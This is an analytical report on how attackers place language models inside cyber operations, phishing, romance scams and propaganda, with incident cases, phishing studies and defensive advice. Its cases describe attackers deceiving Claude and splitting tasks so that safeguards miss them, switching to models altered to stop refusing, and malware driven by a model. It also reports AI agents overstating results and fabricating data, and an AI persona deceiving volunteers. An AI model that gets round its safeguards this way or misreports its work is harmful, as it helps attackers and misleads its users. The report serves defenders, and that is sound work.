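Larger budgets may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) compared agents on attack and defence tasks, using a ReAct scaffold with different tools for each. The attack tasks were 39 hacking-competition challenges from Cybench. For defence, the agents searched computer records to answer 31 questions about two simulated security incidents.

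In the main runs, each agent could spend up to $2.10 per task, except for one model with a lower limit. The researchers then replayed the runs and counted a task as failed if the agent had spent more than $0.80 on it. The table shows results for three models that had the $2.10 limit. The attack figures are shares of challenges solved, and the defence figures are shares of the available points.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 limit → full budget | Defence, $0.80 limit → full budget |
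|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |

On the attack tasks, the strongest model, GPT-5.5, gained least from the larger budget, the opposite of AISI's finding. This was partly because it had fewer failures left to fix, but the extra money also removed a smaller share of them, about 30% compared with a little over 40% for the other two models. GPT-5.5 usually solved a challenge before spending 80 cents, so the lower limit rarely stopped it. These challenges are much shorter than a 32-step attack, and a strong model that can finish quickly has less use for extra budget. Prices also differ, so the same 80 cents buys more tokens from some models than from others.

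In defence tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained almost nothing from a spending limit above 80 cents. Raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 moved its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra searches often come after the agent has already missed the important evidence. In attack tasks, by contrast, a longer run gives the agent more chances to recover from a false start.

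However, the difference between attack and defence is not consistent across models. GPT-5.5 gained almost 7 points from the larger budget on defence and less than 3 on attack. Opus 4.8 levelled off on defence partly because it already had more than 90% of the points. Some models may also have seen the defence questions during training, since GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 earned 50% to 55% of the points without access to the records. The result is therefore only preliminary evidence that larger budgets favour attackers.

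Safeguards had a larger effect than budget in the same experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the attack challenges in its first set of runs because it refused most of them. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model solved 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed between the two sets of runs. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack challenge on every attempt, so its score of zero does not measure its ability.

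### How ranges differ from defended networks

The Last Ones is an easier target than a well-protected company. Its designers planted a route through the network, and the agent starts with access to it. The range has no security staff or defensive software, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Zero Energy has stronger controls and no planted route, but it also has no security team watching. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of attack ability should include active defenders.

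Defenders could change which kinds of improvement matter most. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that keep a record of earlier attempts. An attacker can examine a copy of a program on their own machine as often as they like, but a login page may lock an account after several failures. Repeated attempts are therefore much more useful against targets that can be reset.

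Suppose one model succeeds in 30% of its attempts and another in 70%. If each can make five independent attempts, their chances of at least one success are 83% and 99.8%, a difference of 17 points. If the first failure alerts the defenders and ends the attack, the difference is 40 points. When a test range allows many retries, a weaker model may therefore look closer to a strong one than it would be against a defended network.

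Defences might also stop both models, or give an advantage to the one that attracts less attention over the one that completes more steps. AISI has said it plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

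## Where can an attacker put a language model inside a larger system?

An agent on a cyber range tries to carry out a whole attack, but real attackers often give the model a smaller job and leave the rest to people and ordinary software. The job determines how good the model has to be and how much a better model would help. The table divides these jobs into five roles.

| Role | What ordinary software does | What the model adds | What people still do |
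|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Runs the chat | Answers questions, explains and corrects code | Choose targets, judge the answers, carry out the attack |
| Writer | Gathers details about recipients, sends messages | Writes a different message for each person | Choose the victims and exploit their replies |
| Component of a malicious program | Runs on the victim's device, calls the model, acts on the answer | Interprets the situation or supplies missing code | Write and spread the program, set its goal |
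| Operator | Runs tools and returns their results | Chooses each action in light of the last result | Set the goal, often provide the first access |
| Coordinator | Starts agents, passes messages, stores shared records | Divides the job and deals with failures | Set up the system and use what it collects |

### Adviser

Attackers most often use language models as other people do, for research and for fixing code, according to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report on AI misuse. The February edition (2026) gives the example of UNC795, a group based in China whose members consulted Google's model, Gemini, several days a week at every stage of their attacks. Gemini did not comply when they tried to create tools that broke Google's rules, and Google disabled the assets behind the activity.

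A language model acting as an adviser can be useful without being very reliable, because a skilled user notices bad answers. If the suggested code fails, the user sees the error and asks again. A better model makes fewer mistakes for the user to catch, so it can help people with less skill. It can also answer questions that were too hard for earlier models.

One case in the May edition shows how valuable such help can be. A group of criminals planned to attack many organisations at once through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that an AI model helped them find the flaw and write a program to exploit it. The program required a valid login, which the criminals still had to get some other way. Google found the program first and may have prevented the attack.

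### Writer

APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, gave Gemini the biography of a person it wanted to reach and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a response. It also used Gemini to translate text and explain unfamiliar phrases. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that people have long recognised phishing by its poor grammar and lack of cultural context, both of which models can fix.

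Messages don't have to be very convincing when each one is a separate attempt. An unconvincing email loses only one recipient, so a campaign with a 1% success rate still catches about ten people in a thousand. A model that doubles the success rate doubles the number of victims, but the gains don't compound as they do in a long chain of steps. Long conversations require a better model, because one implausible reply can end them.

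### Component of a malicious program

Malware traditionally contains all the instructions it will carry out, but some newer malware gets some of its instructions from a language model while it runs. The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had begun to use such malware in active operations.

PROMPTSPY, which the May 2026 edition describes, is malware that infects Android phones. It sends a small Gemini model a goal and a description of what is on the screen. The model returns an action, such as a tap at a certain point, and the malware performs it. This is the ordinary agent loop running on a victim's phone. The security company ESET, which discovered PROMPTSPY, found that the malware used the model to keep itself running. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes the malware's developers also had other uses in mind,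 because they supply the goal separately from the rest of the request.

A small, cheap model is good enough here because each question is narrow, though it has to answer in the right format every time. A better model could handle unfamiliar apps and longer series of actions. Because the attacker depends on an outside model, the model's developer also has a chance to intervene. Google, for example, disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY.

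But a developer may have trouble recognising such calls. Another program, HONESTCUE, has Gemini write code, then runs that code to fetch more malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the request is not malicious in itself and becomes harmful only as part of the larger program. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about phishing emails. Google suspects that one person or a small group with limited skill made HONESTCUE, and that they were probably still testing the idea.

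### Operator

By February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found a tool advertised for creating autonomous agents but no evidence that anyone had used such capabilities in real attacks. By May, it had analysed a group with suspected links to China that used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a lasting record of what it learned about the target's systems and used it to choose its next tool. The attackers also used a scaffold with several agents to look for weaknesses and confirm them. Google does not report whether either target was breached.

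Operating tools requires a more capable model than the other roles do, because mistakes can accumulate over a long series of actions and alert the defenders. A better model therefore helps most in this role when the attack is long. The scaffold can reduce the capability required, as the Incalmo layer did for a small model, and so can a person who takes over at the steps where the model tends to fail.

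### Coordinator

Google's September edition describes a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal login details from others. CyberInsider reports that the attacker gave an AI coding chatbot prepared instructions, and several agents then managed scans and resolved errors without continuous human input. The attacker built and launched the operation in under six hours, and it compromised thousands of credentials. Google's researchers considered the techniques familiar but the speed and independence new. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* argues that such automation gives smaller groups a reach once typical of states.

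This job suits a team of agents because it splits into many similar, independent parts. Kim and colleagues found that using teams improved performance on tasks of that kind and reduced it on short sequences of dependent steps. A better model can divide the work more sensibly and recover from more failures. It may also make the team unnecessary if a single agent can do the job.

People still do some of the work in these systems, though a shrinking part of it. As of September, Google had not seen attackers discover new flaws and exploit them against real targets fully autonomously, according to CyberInsider. One espionage group with links to China had tried to design an agent that would observe a target and reason about what to do, but had not managed to build it. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that attackers increasingly use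 autonomous frameworks with several agents. Mancini (2026), writing in *The Hill*, quotes Google as saying that some of these now analyze software updates, identify the flaw each one fixes and build an attack on it without human involvement. The software's makers already know about those flaws, so this is a lesser feat than autonomously discovering and exploiting new ones.

### Several models in one system

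A system can also use different models for different parts of the work. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that testing models one at a time can overlook misuse that becomes possible when someone combines them.

Attackers already use more than one model. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a group linked to China that used several models to write attack code, draft phishing messages and fix errors. Criminals can also buy several models combined in one product. The sellers of Xanthorox advertised it as a custom, privately hosted AI for producing malware and phishing, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. In such cases, each model's developer may see only part of what the attacker is doing.

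### Personalised phishing compared with human work

Threat reports show which roles attackers have tried giving a language model, but seldom how well the model performed compared with a person. Researchers have made this comparison for phishing by sending harmless test emails and counting how many people clicked a link. The most useful comparisons involve spear phishing, in which the sender tailors each email to its recipient.

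*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) assigned each of 101 people one of four kinds of email. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) ran an experiment on the 7,741 employees of a German university.

| Kind of email | Click rate, Heiding and colleagues | Click rate, Czybik and colleagues |
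|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam or generic email written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic email written by AI | – | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | – |
| Written by human experts for the target | 54% | 24.2% |

The small study found that AI matched human experts, while the large one found that a person did more than twice as well as AI. The small study is weak evidence that the two perform equally well, because with about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for experts and AI could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

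The studies also used different models. Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models that could run on their own computers, and they describe their result as a conservative lower bound. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the small study, reports evaluating leading models. Better models may therefore explain part of the difference in results, but the participants and emails differed too. The university's employees had received a warning and training material a week before the first emails arrived.

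Studies from different years also suggest that model quality matters. In an earlier experiment with 112 people, summarised by Czybik and colleagues, emails written by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79%. Heiding and colleagues wrote in the 2024 version of their study that models had needed human help to match experts a year earlier. The 2026 publication reports the same click rates as the 2024 version, so those rates reflect models that are now at least two years old. None of these experiments changed only the model, so they cannot show how much a better one adds.

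The large study's main comparison probably overstates the benefit of personalisation. Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. But most of the generic emails went to employees for whom the researchers had found no public information, and those people may behave differently. The researchers also sent generic emails, half of them written by AI, to 600 employees with public information. In this more comparable group, click rates were 5.6% to 7.6% for the AI's generic email, depending on how much information was public, and 6.3% to 12.7% for its personalised emails. On average, personalisation raised the rate by about half, though this estimate is rough because only 300 people in the group received the AI's generic email.

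More information did not make the emails more effective. Employees with the longest public profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate of other employees. The models reused less of the source wording when they had more material to summarise, a problem that better models might reduce. People with long profiles may also be more careful.

In a separate experiment, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) found a modest benefit from deeper personalisation. Across participants' 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages on a scale from 0 to 100, the most personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalised. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated AI-written emails 4.17 for realism, while another rated existing phishing emails 3.77. Ratings are weaker evidence than clicks, because participants know they are judging emails.

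AI's clearest advantage is cost. In the university experiment, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent seven minutes on each email and got one click for every 29 minutes of work. The AI system spent about three cents on each email and got one click for every 30 cents. Writing to all 3,310 recipients by hand would have taken about 390 hours. AI can therefore reach far more victims even if each of its emails works less well than one written by a person. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

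These click rates don't measure how often attackers would break in, because a click is only the first step and the university let the test emails past its spam filter. Models can also help filter phishing emails. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and flagged no legitimate email as phishing.

### Scams that last for weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks winning a victim's affection or friendship before suggesting a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust, mainly through scripted text conversations. The other 13% included the managers who took the victims' money,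 the money launderers and the technical staff.

Language models already assist with scam conversations. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that their operations used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. A worker still copied the text into the chat. None of the interviewees described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was cheaper than paying for a model. Lower prices might therefore change these operations more than better models would.

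Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust by itself. They told volunteers that they would chat with two people for a week, but one of the two was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The conversations were platonic and by text only. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Among the 22 volunteers who finished, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the person's. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

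The difference in compliance is about six people, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training who took part during their normal working day, not professional scammers. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps and gave different reasons. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised its attention and warmth. The experiment shows that a model can keep up a false identity for a week and gain people's trust, but not that it would do better than an experienced criminal.

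It also stopped well short of theft. All the insiders said the operations hand victims over to senior specialists before asking for large sums, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect this stage to remain human even if AI takes over the earlier conversations.

Three commercial or public filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations that researchers tested. The friendly messages are harmless without the fake investment at the end, so a filter that checks only those messages has little to detect.

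### Propaganda

Most of the evidence on propaganda comes from threat reports, which do not compare AI with human work. The February and May editions of Google's report found that groups from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used AI for research, translation, writing and images, but gained no breakthrough capability. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not seen anyone successfully automate a campaign. By May, the groups were better at building their own software, and some used AI narration more. The Russian campaign Operation Overload probably used AI to copy real journalists' voices in false videos.

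A more ambitious attacker could have a model run many fake personas that answer real people and support each other. Iranian operators have used AI to help create false personas, according to Mitchell, but as of September Google had not observed anyone successfully using interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. Such campaigns may exist without Google's knowledge, because Google can most easily see misuse of its own models and convincing fake accounts are hard to find.

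### Where better models should help less

Stealing passwords suits automation unusually well, because a system can check quickly and almost perfectly whether a stolen password works, and so can make full use of retries. CyberInsider reports that Google found a system that organised and validated more than 23,800 stolen passwords and access keys.

A system that writes propaganda has no reliable way to check whether it works. The system can count views and replies, but neither shows whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, and the effect may take months to appear. Writing more versions of an article helps little if the system can't tell which one persuades people. A better model may still write better articles, but scaffolding helps it less here than on tasks where the system can check the results.

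Retrying helps less when feedback is slow, even if the result is clear. A program that tests each attempt in a minute finishes ten attempts in ten minutes. If each result takes two weeks and the next attempt depends on it, ten attempts take twenty weeks. In a romance-baiting scam, weeks may pass before the scammers know whether an approach has worked.

Work that the model cannot take over also limits how much an operation can grow. Suppose AI did all the conversational work in the 300-person division that Gressel and colleagues describe. The number of victims the operation could handle would then depend on the 39 people in the remaining jobs. Even if all 300 people could do those jobs, capacity would grow by a factor of at most 300 / 39, or about 7.7. A more persuasive model would not raise that limit, although it could increase how much money each victim loses.

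In biology, a model can explain a laboratory technique in seconds, but someone still needs the equipment, materials and manual skill to carry it out. Experiments take days or weeks, and a failed one may not reveal what went wrong. A high score on written biology questions is therefore poor evidence of how much a model would help a person in a laboratory. Controlled trials can measure this more directly by giving only some participants access to a model and comparing how well each group does the lab work.

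## What have attackers built, and what did their systems do?

Most documented cases in which an AI system carried out a large part of an attack are break-ins to computer networks. In the cases described in most detail, people set the goal and the system did most of the routine work, usually with familiar techniques. The systems worked fast and on many targets at once, but some made mistakes that wasted their operators' time.

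### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations and steal information. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers broke into "a handful" of them.

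The attackers built a framework that used Claude as both coordinator and operator. It divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and assigned them to separate agents. It also recorded progress, so an attack could resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened. The agents mostly used open-source tools that professional security testers also use. The attackers' own software connected these tools to the model but added few new ways of breaking in. The attackers lied to the model about who they were, and each small task looked legitimate by itself.

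Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, the individual steps of each attack. People chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a weakness, whether to use stolen passwords on other machines and which data to take. In one example, agents spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In another, agents spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review.

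In the first example, the agents worked between 6 and 120 times as long as the person, so one reviewer could have overseen at least six such attacks at once. At that rate, five reviewers could have handled all 30 targets, although other people would still have had to build the framework and check its results.

The estimate of 80% to 90% is rough. Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests. The rate at times reached several operations per second, which is faster than a person can work, so software must have been issuing the requests. But a thousand automatic password tests and one decision about whom to attack are hard to measure on the same scale, so the estimate is weak evidence of who did the difficult part.

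The system's main failure was reporting false results. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A better scaffold could probably fix part of this problem, because software can test a password automatically, but checking whether a stolen document is valuable is harder.

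The sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. It also found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some networks. If so, closing the accounts would not have removed the intruders from those networks.

### Google's September report

A year after that campaign, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the case in which a criminal's team of agents stole thousands of login details. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the theft to someone who was probably after money. The agents changed their network addresses without an operator.

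Accounts differ on whether the attacker or the agents made the first break-in. SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled the agents, while ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributes the break-in to the agents too. The difference matters because getting into a network can be a separate problem from using the access.

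SecurityBrief describes another intrusion from the September report, in which the attacker wanted the victim's computing power. The attacker used an exposed access key to enter an organisation's cloud account, turned on its AI services and requested more GPUs to run AI. An attacker who can do this can run a large amount of inference at the victim's expense. Google disabled accounts and other assets connected with several of the campaigns in the report.

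### ARTEX

The 2025 espionage group had to build its own framework, but by the summer of 2026 attackers could download one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, describes a free program for penetration testing, in which security specialists look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents turns it into actions with little further help. ARTEX has no model of its own. It can use many models, and most often runs on cheap Chinese ones.

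The FBI dates ARTEX's release to July 2026, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August. Various attackers have used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Some intrusions took under three hours to go from initial targeting to privileged access, which gives an intruder far more control than an ordinary user has.

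In South Korea, attackers using ARTEX stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack affected customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service from a maker of IT management software. It exposed more than 2,250 further customer accounts, though the attackers did not necessarily take data from all of them. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to groups backed by the Chinese state.

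According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly good at finding and exploiting systems that receive little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and applications for employees. A skilled person might not bother to examine hundreds of minor systems, but agents can do so for little money. Attackers may then use one neglected system to reach a more important one. ARTEX agents can also map which organisations trust each other's systems, which helps attackers reach a well-protected company through a weaker supplier.

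Greig describes Amazon research into groups linked to China that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. The groups' agents then used the stolen credentials to make the model calls they needed to find more, and the owners were charged. A budget limit therefore restrains these attackers less than it would an honest user, at least until the owners notice the charges and cancel the credentials.

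After reports of abuse, the developer denied responsibility for other people's crimes and removed ARTEX from GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 8 October. The FBI found that copies, modified versions and a commercial edition of the framework were still circulating. Anthropic could close the espionage group's accounts, but the author of a published program has no such control over copies of it.

ARTEX's agents produce a lot of unusual traffic, which may set off alarms. The FBI also reports that security software blocked the agents when they tried to move to the servers that manage a network's user accounts. But an attack that is easy to notice can still succeed if it finishes before anyone responds.

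On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described ARTEX as an example of a wider shift towards largely automated attacks. Since at least October, attackers have used AI agents against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI applies the term "super intelligence" to ordinary commercial and open-weight language models.

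### One operator with twelve agents

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of what can go wrong for an attacker. One operator based in Taiwan built a system of 12 agents, partly from open-source penetration-testing frameworks. Some agents built and maintained the system, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The operator targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and emergency services. Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency service providers, and the theft of medical and personal data.

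Commercial models helped to build the system but refused every request to find or exploit weaknesses. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their refusals included lectures on the law. The operator then switched to models that had been altered to stop refusing such requests. These were less effective and ran on the operator's own hardware, which had limited computing power.

The agents also worked badly without supervision. They made mistakes, invented results and sometimes produced more information than one person could handle. The operator had told them not to ask for help, so they made decisions that a person might have made differently, such as skipping a Honduran military base because they considered it outside their task. In the 2025 campaign, by contrast, people approved the main steps. Removing those approvals saves time but lets an agent's misunderstandings go uncorrected.

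### Google's November report and CyberStrikeAI

Google's descriptions of the threat changed quickly during the autumn. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, says that in September only "forward leaning adversaries" were starting to move from simple prompts to agents. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold". *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state-backed groups and criminals were adopting multi-agent frameworks, which speed up multi-stage attacks.

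The frameworks in the November report that turn software updates into attacks leave organisations less time to install each update safely.

Two weeks later, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) reported Microsoft's findings on CyberStrikeAI, another framework designed for authorised testing. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) summarises an intrusion in which an attacker used CyberStrikeAI against an internet service provider. The operation was searching subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command that investigators recovered, and by 13 minutes it had installed a means of control on three more servers.

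When the network blocked direct outside connections, the operation set up another server as a relay within minutes. When a step failed, the framework adjusted its tools and tried again. Several tasks ran in parallel, and data collection continued while the attack spread to other servers.

Defenders contained the intrusion within a few hours. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes that Microsoft does not call the attack fully autonomous. A person may have directed the operation and left the individual steps to the software.

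Microsoft saw similar behaviour in seven other intrusions, including attacks on a government body, a national rail operator, a retailer and two universities. This is weaker evidence than a link to an attacker's copy of CyberStrikeAI. The FBI notes that attacks with different AI frameworks resemble each other and has published advice on telling ARTEX apart from the others.

### How reliable are the reports?

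Most of these accounts come from companies that sell AI models, security products or both. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the November findings together with a defence product that uses Gemini. Anthropic recommends in its report that security teams use AI for defence, and Microsoft and Acronis sell security software. These companies also have some of the best evidence, because they can examine their own services and customers' networks. Anthropic's admission that attackers misused its own product makes its report more credible. Commercial interest probably affects which cases the companies choose and how dramatic the titles are more than it affects details such as the number of servers involved.

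Unlike these companies, the FBI has nothing to sell, but its November alert cites published research for many of its figures. A number that appears in both the alert and a company's report may therefore have only one source.

The reports also count different things. Anthropic counts organisations, Google counts stolen credentials, and the FBI counts people and customer accounts. One break-in can produce thousands of credentials or expose tens of thousands of people, so it makes little sense to add or rank these numbers. The number of organisations an attacker tried to enter is also a poor measure of harm. The Acronis case, for example, had hundreds of targets but only a few confirmed break-ins.

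The number of ARTEX installations is uncertain too. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels reachable from the internet. The FBI cites this count and adds that the true number is probably much higher, since many installations sit behind firewalls. But the count does not separate criminals from researchers and people who use ARTEX for legitimate testing, its intended purpose. The number of attackers could therefore be higher or lower than 1,600.

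The reported times are hard to compare because they begin and end at different points.

| Case | Reported time | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example from the 2025 espionage campaign | 1 to 4 hours | First scan of the target | Exploration of the network after the break-in |
| Theft of credentials in Google's September report | Under 6 hours | Planning, or the break-in before it | Theft of thousands of login details |
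| Some ARTEX intrusions | Under 3 hours | Initial targeting | Privileged access |
| CyberStrikeAI at an internet service provider | 7 minutes | First recovered command on a server | Search of subscriber records |

CyberStrikeAI's seven minutes aren't directly comparable to the three hours for ARTEX, because the CyberStrikeAI attacker could already run commands on a server when the seven minutes began. Microsoft notes that its timings leave out any earlier preparation. To measure how much time the AI saved, researchers would need to know how long skilled people take to attack the same networks.

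Investigators are also more likely to learn about some attacks than others. A noisy agent is easier to notice than a quiet one. Anthropic can observe the use of Claude but not of other companies' models, and Acronis could study its case closely because it could examine the operator's whole system. More careful attackers may be missing from the record. But failed attacks that did no damage rarely lead to detailed reports, so the published cases may make AI attacks look more successful than they usually are.

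### Easier, or only faster and cheaper?

The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once with complex methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more emphasis on speed and cost. It said on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, with ARTEX the framework receiving the most attention (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But it found that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel", and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The NCSC attributes the lower costs largely to freely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models.

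These two views are compatible. A typical attacker already knows how to use the standard tools but a beginner does not, so a framework that runs those tools automatically could give a beginner new abilities while only saving a typical attacker time. The weaknesses they exploit could be old in both cases.

The published cases support the NCSC's claim about speed and cost better than the FBI's claim about expertise. Anthropic describes the 2025 group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Microsoft blames state-backed groups for the ConnectWise attack, and the operator in the Acronis case assembled a complicated system. These attackers might have managed some break-ins without AI. Showing that a framework makes novices dangerous would require evidence about what the same people could do without it.

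But free frameworks now spare attackers from designing a scaffold, which needed expertise. The 2025 group had to write software to coordinate its agents and tools, and less than a year later ARTEX provided a ready-made version. An attacker who downloads it still needs a model, a target and some way to profit from the result.

Old techniques can do more harm when they take less work, even if each attack is less likely to succeed. In an invented example, a skilled team has time to attack 50 organisations and breaks into 10% of them, which gives 5 victims. If a framework lets the same team attack 1,000 organisations but only 2% of the attacks succeed, there are 20 victims. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

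It is less clear how much the total number of successful attacks has grown. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software makers were finding far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks. That number can rise while the total stays the same if existing attackers switch to AI frameworks.

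The NCSC found that some of the attacks interrupted services, while others gave intruders a foothold from which people or agents could continue, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

The judgement that the attacks are not novel may also soon be out of date. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, warns that progress in leading models changes the risk for every organisation. This warning doesn't necessarily contradict the November assessment, which described past attacks, mostly with frameworks that can run on cheap models. Leading models can do more, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra showed on AISI's hardest range.

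### Which defences worked?

The defense that most clearly worked was endpoint protection, software on individual computers that detects and blocks suspicious actions. In at least one ARTEX intrusion, it stopped several attempts to move from one machine to the servers that control user accounts. The agents had already broken into the network, so the protection only limited the damage. The FBI also observed agents looking for machines without endpoint protection, which makes gaps in coverage dangerous. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has no endpoint protection.

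Blocking outgoing connections worked less well at the internet service provider, where the operation took only minutes to find another route. A barrier works much better if the network isolates the affected machine after the first failed attempt.

The speed of these attacks is a good reason to respond automatically. At the internet service provider, containment within a few hours limited the attack, but the search of subscriber records had begun after seven minutes. A security team that took an hour to investigate an alarm would have been too late to protect those records. In its December announcement, the FBI therefore recommends that systems cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and that people review the decision afterwards. Automatic responses to false alarms will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

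Most of the FBI's other advice is ordinary security practice. The FBI recommends that organisations keep a full list of the systems they expose to the internet, including minor and forgotten ones, and remove access that nobody needs. Credentials for automated services should expire quickly and allow only specific tasks, so that a stolen one is less useful. The FBI also warns against fixing flaws only in order of their individual severity, because AI agents can quickly combine several minor mistakes into a route to an important system. Fixing one mistake may block the whole route, even if that mistake looked harmless.

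Organisations can also run automated attacks on their own networks to find such routes before attackers do. Frameworks made for penetration testing are useful for this, so it is hard to restrict them without also hurting defenders. A yearly test at a human team's pace may miss weaknesses that an agent would find between tests.

Model providers have their own defences. Anthropic and Google closed accounts after they detected attacks, and refusals made the operator in the Acronis case use less effective models. Both measures do little against someone who runs an altered open-weight model on private hardware.

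## Which models do attackers use, and how much does model quality decide?

ARTEX, the free attack framework, works with almost any model, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, so its users' choices give some idea of what attackers value. The FBI reports in its November alert that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and DeepSeek's cheap Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when a user describes the work as penetration testing.

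### When a cheaper model is good enough

Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, says the ARTEX campaigns did not need a leading model because they automated familiar techniques and used no previously unknown flaws. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The attackers had found services that returned sensitive records to unauthorized users, and they repeated the requests in bulk, which takes more patience than skill.

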